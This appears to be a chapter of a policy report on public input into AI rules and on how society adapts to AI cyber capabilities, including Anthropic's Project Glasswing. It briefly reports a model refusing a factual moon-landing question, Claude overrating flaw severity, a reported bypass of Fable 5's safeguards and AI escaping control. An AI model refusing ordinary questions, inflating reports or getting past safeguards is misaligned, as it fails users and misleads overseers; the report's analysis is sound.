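In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a democratic process as one where a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and then decides. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish a report about 14 weeks after OpenAI picked the winners.

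The teams could write their own questions or choose from OpenAI's list, which included when an AI assistant should give medical advice or offer emotional support. OpenAI limited the programme to how models behave because it could then compare versions of a model in A/B tests. It acknowledged that people could also deliberate about where AI is used or who benefits from it. The results were not binding, "at least for now", and OpenAI said the answers mattered less than improving the process.

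OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024) reported what ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries, had learned. Many found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most struggled to recruit people with poor internet access. A team in the Philippines had trouble transcribing its discussions because speech-recognition software worked badly in Tagalog and other local languages.

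The Collective Dialogues team looked for rules that people from opposing camps could support. Every guideline it produced with American participants, including one on vaccine information, had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents. But in each session, a few people thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions. The majority outvoted them, and they strongly disagreed with the outcome.

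If opinions really change from day to day, a developer that consults the public only once may train its model on views people soon drop. The participants seem to have recognized this, since on average 85% backed a clause requiring regular updates to the policy as people understood AI better and its abilities grew. OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape its models. In August 2025 the company reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about its Model Spec, found that they mostly agreed with it, and changed some passages where they didn't. OpenAI alone decided which disagreements deserved a change.

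### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic went further and trained a model on what the public said. The company trains Claude partly with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles called the constitution. A grader model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle, and its choices help train the chatbot. Anthropic's staff had written the list, and the company wanted to know what would happen if other people wrote it.

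*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Each had to vote on about 30 statements before adding any. They didn't discuss the statements with each other, so the exercise was somewhere between a poll and a deliberative forum.

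The organisers made several decisions that affected the result. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because participants in earlier trials had submitted off-topic or meaningless statements. The researchers assumed this would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% may well have wanted different things from AI. The recruitment company's system also didn't let the researchers match the sample by race.

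Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators kept 275. Many of the rest were duplicates or nonsense. The moderators also removed statements that a constitution could not put into effect, such as one saying that AI should report illegal activity. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, gives another example, a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records. That was a view about who should have the technology, which the process could not take into account.

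The researchers then needed a way to choose among the 275. Polis had sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement *s* by multiplying the estimated chances that a member of each group would agree:

score(*s*) = *P*(agree | group A) × *P*(agree | group B)

Multiplying the groups' agreement rates protects minorities. Suppose that group A has 800 members and group B has 200, and that 95% of A but only 40% of B agree with a statement. Overall, 84% of people agree with it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The researchers' cut-off was 0.723, so even a statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would have scored 0.72 and narrowly missed it.

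The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, because they thought the training was more likely to work with a list of similar length. They didn't derive this cut-off from any theory of consent. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that".

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities, and tended to ask for good behaviour rather than forbid bad behaviour. The score filtered out real disagreements, so neither a statement putting the common good ahead of individual rights nor one putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare got into the constitution. This method is good at finding rules that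 nearly everyone accepts, but a society also has to settle questions on which people disagree.

To test the text's effect, the researchers trained two small models that were identical except for the constitution. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% with the public constitution and 72.4% with Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The model trained with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was especially large for disability.

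Human raters hardly distinguished between the two models. Anthropic's account reports no significant difference, while the text of the paper by Huang and colleagues gives the model with the company's constitution a lead of 22 points for harmlessness, which was only just significant. These are Elo points, as in chess, so the expected share of comparisons that the leading model wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.53,

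or 53%, where 50% would mean no difference.

Unexpectedly, the public model's answers to survey questions about politics resembled Americans' answers slightly less than the other model's did, by two or three percentage points for every political group. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, so declining to take sides was probably what they wanted. The public model was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing had been faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

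The experiment shows that a developer can train a model on principles from the public without making it noticeably less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public gets the behaviour it asked for, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They also used the same training prompts for both models, which Anthropic called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles were unrelated to them.

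When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from this research. The public's input therefore had some effect on the product, but a small one. Anthropic chose the principle, and the participants had no say in whether it used the others.

### Larger samples

Other trials have involved more people. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, describes the forums that Meta has run since 2022. The first, with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, put nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 and 2024 Meta held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants discussed questions such as how open a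 chatbot should be with its users and how long a company should keep their data. Landemore considers the forums proof that deliberation can work on a large scale, but she calls them one-off pilots that measured sentiment.

In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Alice Siu (2025), associate director of the Stanford lab, gives some reason to doubt the influence of Meta's forums. After journalists reported on Meta's internal guidelines for AI in 2025, she wrote that small groups often decide such rules "behind closed doors". Two rounds of public deliberation had not made Meta's rule-writing more open, though this doesn't show that Meta ignored the forums, which covered particular questions.

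Anthropic has reached the most people. According to Landemore, in one week in 2025 an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. They lived in 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. An interviewer can follow up on a surprising answer, which isn't possible in a poll. However, participants talked to an AI model instead of to one another, and a developer can't learn what its users would forbid by asking what they hope for. Anthropic was also asking its own customers, so much of this was close to market research.

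In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels describes Engaged California, an AI-assisted website for public deliberation. The state's Office of Data and Innovation hosts it, and its topics include AI's effects on work and society. Unlike Meta or Anthropic, a state can turn a recommendation into a law that applies to every company. Tino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court who helped design the platform, has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He has said that democracies must set the terms for AI's advance.

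### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore advised OpenAI on its grants. In her view, the trials have already shown that public input can work, but companies now lack the will to use it. Her ideal is deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading to a global citizens' assembly. She doubts there is time, so in August 2026 she proposed three tiers that would start at different speeds.

The first would be a consultation run by AI models through the chatbots people already use. ChatGPT alone had more than a billion monthly users by June. The models would ask what people want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it, then draft a short statement that most people could accept. Landemore thinks this could take a few months. The organisers could report each region separately to show any disagreements, for example between Western countries that stress privacy and African countries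 that stress development.

In the second tier, people would deliberate with one another online, with AI models as facilitators, to test the draft and replace parts of it. The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, followed by a global assembly that could approve, change or discard the earlier results. If time ran out, the world would at least have the first draft.

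The first tier depends heavily on the companies, which would own both the channel and the models that summarise the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with the World Values Survey. It found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in the countries surveyed and understated the differences between people. Summaries by such models could distort what the public said. She suggests having several models debate each other, which would leave a record of their disagreements for people to inspect, though she admits that a few laboratories would still control all the models.

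Nobody could enforce the final text in court. Landemore compares it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate daily but which has gained weight over decades. She also wants countries and companies to lose access to joint safety research or preferential chip supplies if they refuse to take part. But the companies and governments that control the chips would have to impose that penalty, including on each other.

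### An assembly to set the pace

In September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, Landemore made a more ambitious proposal with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of laboratories and national governments.

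They compare the race between laboratories, and the larger one between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Each prefers a share of the stag and would leave only out of fear that the others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting no matter what the others do.

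Suppose a laboratory values a safe, shared pace at 3 and a risky lead at 1, and gets nothing if it slows down while a rival races ahead. Slowing down is then the better choice if there is more than a one-in-three chance that every rival also slows down. With five rivals that are each independently 80% likely to do so, the chance is just under 33%, as in the GPT-2 example, so the laboratory races. If better information raises its confidence in each rival to 90%, the chance becomes 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the laboratory slows down without being forced to.

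Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires verification and a witness all sides trust. Outside evaluators can provide some of the verification, but evaluators who are brought in by the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own risk limits won't reassure a rival government. Citizens chosen by lot would have no company or state to protect. They still couldn't look inside a data centre, so they would have to rely on evaluators with real access.

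The argument also depends on the laboratories' preferences. If a laboratory valued the lead at 4 in the example, it would race even if it were certain everyone else would wait, so no witness could change its mind. Landemore and Tang assume that a lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. Someone who thinks the danger is small, or that a rival's victory would be just as ruinous, has no reason to accept that assumption.

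Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for sortition in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI*. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Landemore recalled proposing with the philosopher John Tasioulas that an assembly of people from all over the world replace or supplement OpenAI's appointed board members.

Tang has also seen a government act on such a process. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry, which she then led, texted 200,000 random phone numbers about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-generated likenesses of famous people. About 450 people then discussed the problem online in small groups. They favoured making platforms check who was advertising and share liability for fraud, and in July the legislature passed a law imposing similar duties. Fraud was already a political priority, so some law might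 have passed anyway. But the ministry had asked a narrow question it could act on, unlike the organisers of most of the other trials.

### The citizens' track

Campaigners are trying to get citizens into international meetings that governments already hold. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, complained that the February 2025 AI summit in Paris included very few public voices. They pointed to a global citizens' assembly then being set up, which would start with climate change.

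Connected by Data, a British campaign group, had already listed several options in its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024). Regional panels could comment on scientific reports before a summit and send delegates to it, or an independent global assembly could work alongside assemblies that communities organised themselves. The group is now interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, which wants to make both community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. The Track's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly.

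The campaign launched a white paper around the time of its Geneva events in July 2026, and at the end of that month it published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it held workshops online and in the United States to design a toolkit for community assemblies. It hasn't yet had a chance to show that governments would act on the results. If a track only sends a report to the dialogue, governments could ignore it as freely as they can an ordinary consultation.

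### What three governments did with comments

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) is the best comparison of how governments have treated public input on AI. It covers consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States, whose governments all published the comments they received. Aaronson and Moreno sorted respondents by type, then looked at how each government publicised its consultation, what information it gave people and whether it showed that it had used their answers. They rated the results on a standard scale of public participation that runs from informing people to letting them make the final decision.

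| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models with published weights | A national roadmap for ethical AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Time to comment | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 | Two months in 2023 |
| Submissions | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 36% of published submissions |
| Evidence of use | A report that said the agency had sought comment | A claim that comments had improved the roadmap | A report linking concerns to planned measures |

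The consultations drew about one submission for every million people in the United States, every 700,000 in Colombia and every 50,000 in Australia. The American agency announced its consultation mainly through official notices and speeches at think tanks, and asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia released its draft roadmap two days before its consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and at least one respondent had trouble finding it.

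Colombia published the final roadmap six days after comments closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had carefully analysed the responses and incorporated relevant ones. But the final document kept the draft's structure and content, and didn't mark any changes that came from the public. Six days might have been enough to read all 73 responses, but it is very little time to change a national plan.

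Australia held twelve meetings, including a virtual town hall with 345 people, and its interim response explained what officials had heard and what they would do. For example, the government set up a temporary expert group after submitters called for specialist oversight.

Aaronson and Moreno concluded that all three governments had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none had been "responsive", since none had really changed its policies because of the comments. This seems harsh on Australia, where their own evidence links at least one measure to what people had asked for. Their method can also miss influence that officials didn't write down, such as a comment that persuades an official to drop a bad idea before publication. But citizens can't see that influence either. On average, only 32% of people in OECD countries think it likely that their government would adopt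 the opinions expressed in a public consultation.

### Behind closed doors

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums" at which invited guests advised senators. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first, along with other technology executives, union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Journalists and the public could not attend. Schumer wanted a frank discussion, but some senators of both parties complained that it was held in private.

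In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. The forums' guests were more varied than critics sometimes suggest. Many of their written statements are public, but outsiders can't tell how the discussions affected the roadmap. Unlike the three consultations, the forums gave participants the attention of people with power, but ordinary citizens couldn't take part.

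AI companies still write their most important rules mostly by themselves. Landemore criticizes Anthropic for writing the new constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 through the same process as the old one. By her account, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, but not from the tens of millions of people who use Claude. Anthropic had shown three years earlier that it could involve the public. It may have taken the findings from that earlier work into account without asking again, but nobody outside the company could easily check whether it had.

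### A ledger for public input

In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes making such checks possible with a Participation Ledger, a permanent record that links what people contributed to what an organisation changed.

Suppose residents use an image generator to help plan a park, and one notices that it keeps leaving out wheelchair-accessible paths. The ledger records her complaint, along with what she consented to and whether anyone paid her. When the developers change the system, they have to link the change to her complaint and to a test that anyone can repeat, such as a set of prompts with rules for scoring the images. They rerun the test on every new version. If one fails, a community representative can use a "capability voucher" to ask the city to suspend that function until the developers fix it. Residents whose tests keep finding faults earn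 credits, which the city can turn into payment.

Mushkani checked what four urban AI projects had published about public participation in their work. Three gave a proper account of how they had recruited people, and one gave the terms of payment. None fully documented which contributions had led to which changes, although three did so in part. These projects took participation seriously, so records for ordinary products are probably worse.

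A ledger would have helped with several of the cases above. Colombia's ministry would have had to link each comment it had used to a change in the roadmap, and readers could have seen if it had made no such changes. But Mushkani has not yet tried the ledger in a working public service. The ledger records what developers claim to have changed in response to a comment, but they might have made those changes anyway. They could also fill in every field while keeping all the power. A voucher stops nothing unless the organisation using the system has agreed to honour it. The ledger could also put people at risk by showing who had complained.

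### Expertise, speed and control

Anthropic's experiment provides some evidence that randomly chosen citizens can make good decisions about how frontier AI should behave, though many people doubt it because the subject is so technical. The principles the citizens wrote produced a model about as capable as the one trained on the company's principles. Nobody has shown that citizens could judge whether a model is able to design a pathogen, but an assembly doesn't have to make that judgment. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that assemblies set limits in advance on what officials may do, and afterwards review whether the officials acted legitimately. Citizens would decide how much risk to accept, using estimates made by specialists.

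Citizens can also learn about AI before making decisions about it. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans who would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. They would select constitutions for AI models from a pool of drafts, some from the laboratories. Experts from government and industry would write the council's training materials. Whoever briefs an assembly can influence its decisions, so it also needs to hear from critics of the industry and call witnesses of its own choice.

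Speed is a more serious problem. OpenAI took 25 days to go from announcing that GPT-6 Astra might have reached its Critical level in cybersecurity to deciding that it could release the model. No government could have chosen an assembly by lot, briefed it and got a recommendation in that time. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* regards the delay as partly a benefit, because deliberation may slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safe. That only works if the developer has to wait for the assembly before releasing the model. An assembly that had met a year earlier could have decided what evidence of safety the company needed before releasing a Critical model, and officials could have applied that rule within days. Since opinions and models both change, the assembly would have to meet again to revise the rule.

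A company that runs the process also decides what to ask. OpenAI's list was about how assistants should behave, and nobody asked the ten groups whether the company should release a more powerful model. Anthropic's moderators removed ideas about who should have access. There are practical reasons for these limits. A developer can only test what it can change, and vague questions get vague answers. But a company can gain a reputation for listening while keeping the decisions that matter most to its business out of the process.

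An outside body could choose the question, recruit the participants and publish the results, as Landemore and Tang want, but it would still need the developer's help to put those results into a model. Anthropic's researchers were not sure they could have trained their two models without working closely with the method's inventors. A law could require developers to publish a reply to each recommendation, with reasons for any they rejected. This would be a very small burden on developers that already listen to the public.

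### Who is missing from the sample

Landemore's first tier would ask people through chatbots, and Anthropic interviewed its own users. Both methods can reach many people, but a large sample doesn't correct for leaving out those who don't use chatbots. Suppose that a third of a population uses chatbots, and that 30% of users and 70% of non-users want strict limits on them. Then about 57% of the whole population wants strict limits. A random survey of 81,000 users would find about 30% support, with a margin of error of only 0.3 percentage points. A random survey of 1,000 people from the whole population would have a margin of about 3 points, but its estimate would be close to 57%. OpenAI's grant teams found this kind of bias among the people they recruited online, who were more enthusiastic about AI.

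Landemore accepts that a text based on users alone would have limited legitimacy. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women entirely, and later generations corrected them instead of starting again. But those corrections took a long time, and the people left out had to fight for them. Her later tiers are supposed to correct the draft much sooner, but they might never happen if companies treat the draft as finished.

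Selection by lot avoids the bias towards users but has the smaller problem that it can leave out minority groups by chance. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random assembly of 100 has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including none of its members. Organisers can reserve places only for groups they have thought of. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks AI tools that summarise what people say could allow larger assemblies. To include Tagalog speakers, those tools would first have to transcribe Tagalog correctly.

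## How much time society gets and what it can do with it

Society needs time to decide what people want from AI and to protect them from its effects. Whether two months or two years is enough depends on what schools, hospitals, employers and governments have to do and whether they start doing it.

### From a capability to its harm

Societal adaptation means changing something other than the AI system so that a capability does less harm, even if just as many people have access to it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) compares it with climate policy, where governments can cut emissions but also have to prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

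"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path to harm into five steps. A developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Developers can act on the first two steps, for instance by releasing a model in stages. Adaptation acts on the other three. People can avoid the dangerous use by making it harder or less worthwhile, defend against it so that it fails, or remedy the damage afterward.

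The researchers' running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a message tailored to one victim to trick them into giving access to a computer system.

| Link | What happens | What people could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A developer trains a model that writes convincing personal messages | Train the model to refuse such requests |
| Spread | A criminal gets access to the model | Release it in stages, and close the accounts of people who misuse it |
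| Use | The criminal has it write to the staff of an arms manufacturer | Avoid: keep staff names and contact details private |
| First harm | An employee falls for a message, and the criminal reaches secret files | Defend: train staff, flag suspicious messages, and let very few people open the files |
| Wider impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy: plant false documents among the real ones, and give staff with the necessary know-how less reason to work for that state |

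Some of these measures work much better than others against an attacker who can write messages almost for free. Suppose the manufacturer has 1,000 employees and each message has a 2% chance of fooling its reader. If the company hides half the addresses and training halves the chance to 1%, the expected number of people fooled falls from 20 to five, but the chance that at least one person is fooled is still 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. If only ten people can open the secret files and the criminal has to fool one of them, the chance that he succeeds is about 10%. The company gains more by limiting the damage one mistake can do than by making mistakes a little less likely.

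Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on AI models to become less effective, though they don't want adaptation to replace them. Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. By one estimate, the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. And safeguards can make a model less useful to people trying to cure diseases, for example if it refuses to discuss viruses.

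Adaptation is a cycle of identifying a risk, working out what would reduce it, putting that into practice and checking whether it helped. The researchers call a society resilient if it can keep doing this. Any of these steps can take a long time. People knew that smoking was dangerous for decades before governments did much about it, and harm is often harder to trace to AI than to cigarettes.

### The adaptation buffer

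In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls the time available for this work an "adaptation buffer", meaning the time between the first frontier models with a dangerous capability and the widely available models that later match them. In that period, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues against trying to indefinitely keep dangerous AI away from people who might misuse it. She points out that training the best model costs more every year, while matching any fixed level of ability costs less. She compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil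 contains a little uranium. Restrictions on AI that can help a novice attack a power grid would similarly have to cover more and more people. Toner therefore supports restrictions as a way to gain time, provided people use that time.

Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, and researchers can lengthen it by recognising earlier that the capability is coming. Earlier recognition is less expensive and inconveniences fewer customers. For example, if tests show that this year's models are close to helping novices create a known pathogen, health authorities can start stockpiling protective equipment before any model can provide that help.

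Estimates of the buffer's length vary widely. Toner wrote of a lag of "months or years" between private frontier models and open equivalents. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that models with published weights trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Its index measures general ability, though, and a model can catch up overall and still be poor at hacking. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as its best hacking model within six to 12 months. That would make the buffer about eight to 14 months, counted from Anthropic's announcement of the model in April. But other companies could also keep such models private, so the buffer might be longer than that.

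This time might also end without warning if a thief stole a model's weights, or if someone found a technique that turned models already in circulation into much better hackers. Toner admits that the time may be too short, especially if several dangers arrive at once, and she doesn't claim that buffers help against AI systems that escape human control. People have long experience with criminals who use new tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves.

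### Nine weeks with Mythos

Anthropic tried to create a buffer on purpose in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out how it planned to release the model only to defenders. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use it to search their own systems and other important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. (Open-source software is free for anyone to use and change, and volunteers maintain much of it.)

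Mythos Preview soon found flaws that people had missed for many years. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May, the company and about 50 partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla had used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Anthropic model.

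On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. After the expansion, about 200 organisations had them, or at most about one in a thousand of those likely to need them.

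A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public, exactly nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Anthropic had said on 2 June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone. So it withheld some abilities from the public model. Fable 5 would not answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, and an older model answered them instead, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also released a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5.

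The release therefore ended the buffer only if people could get past Fable 5's restrictions. The US government seems to have feared they could. On 12 June it barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch both off for every customer. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass the restrictions. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and Fortune (2026) reported that global access had returned.

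Some experts doubted that there had been much of a buffer. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he was right, other models already gave attackers the ability that Anthropic was withholding. Anthropic agreed that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, but thought they were worse at finding the subtlest ones and turning them into attacks. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks. This is fairly good evidence that Mythos was ahead of other models in April, though only at exploiting flaws, which is harder than finding them.

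### Finding flaws and fixing them

A software flaw stays dangerous until somebody writes a patch and users install it. Glasswing made finding flaws much faster than fixing them. Anthropic publishes a running count of flaws, of every severity, that its models have found in open-source software since November 2025. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May figures to a mailing list for security specialists, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

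| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23 flaws a week. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 that remained, even if Anthropic sent nothing more. Anthropic had many more to send, because its models had found almost 38,000 possible flaws by November and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

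This projection is probably too gloomy. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may not notice. Some of the reports were sent without an independent check and may be wrong, and others were only days old. Many of the flaws are also less serious than they first appear. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches when its detailed ledger showed 202, so the totals warrant some caution.

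Anthropic reported in May that a flaw of high or critical severity took two weeks to patch on average. At the time, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slow ones and could make patching look faster than it is.

Even if each patch took only two weeks, the nine weeks before Fable 5's release would barely have been enough time to fix a flaw and let users install the patch. The software industry usually gives a maintainer 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes the details. If a patch is ready sooner, the finder waits about 45 more days before publishing so that users can install it. For a flaw reported on 7 April and patched in two weeks, that wait would have ended after 59 days, four days before the release. A flaw reported a week later and patched as quickly would still have been in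 the 45-day wait when Fable 5 came out. If the maintainer had needed the full 90 days, a flaw reported on 7 April would not have been fixed until 6 July.

Companies fixing their own code did much better. In three weeks, business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They had paid staff and didn't have to convince anyone outside the company that a flaw was real. Some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. So nine weeks may have helped Microsoft but been nearly useless to a volunteer who maintains an image library.

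One reason for optimism is that fixing existing software flaws could be a one-time job. Much of the software people rely on has decades of undiscovered flaws, and once somebody fixes them they are gone. If developers also use AI to check new code before they release it, they will add fewer flaws. Defenders would then have a lasting advantage, but they have to get through the backlog first.

### The failures of November 2026

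By November, public databases had listed more than 100,000 new software flaws since January, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Microsoft had fixed 622 flaws in one July release, and Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. In November, Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026).

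Several large American systems failed within a week. Microsoft 365 was down for nearly 24 hours. The Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the country for more than four hours, customers of two large banks couldn't reach their money, and an internal network at the National Security Agency went down. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* that no company or agency had called any of this an attack, so the failures don't show that AI had overwhelmed the country's defences. Microsoft traced its outage to a bug in a July update, and the transport secretary blamed the halt in flights on a contractor who was replacing copper wiring.

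Only the NSA failure had a publicly stated connection to AI, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). The director of national intelligence said the agency had been patching a flaw that researchers had found with a lot of help from AI. So in the one confirmed case, defensive work caused the damage. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no evidence that the failures were connected, but acknowledged that patching can briefly disrupt a system.

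If defenders install a patch before testing it, they may break something, but if they test it for weeks, an attacker may exploit the flaw before they install it. VulnCheck found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But attackers don't exploit most flaws. Of the 100,000 published in 2026, VulnCheck knew of 1,363 that had been used in real attacks, or about 1.4%.

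Suppose a company has 1,000 patches to install, attackers will exploit 14 of the flaws, and each untested patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage. If the company rushes all 1,000, it prevents up to 14 attacks and causes about ten outages. If it can pick out the 100 most dangerous flaws, and these include 12 of the 14, rushing only those patches prevents up to 12 attacks and causes about one outage, and the company can test the other 900 properly. Good information about which flaws matter could therefore prevent more harm than several extra weeks to respond.

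The main event in Britain was a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The department announced on 27 November that some of its online services were disrupted, and it later confirmed the attack. Three days after the announcement, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told members of Parliament that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated the use of AI tools. In the same answer he said the government was confirming that AI had been used, but his office kept to the weaker wording, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*. The government did not say which tools the attackers had used or what the tools had done. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautioned that the claim of AI use was not a completed forensic finding.

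There is better evidence of a wider rise in AI-assisted attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked increase since September, and Burnham said there had been more in November than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The NCSC also found that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and had gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked.

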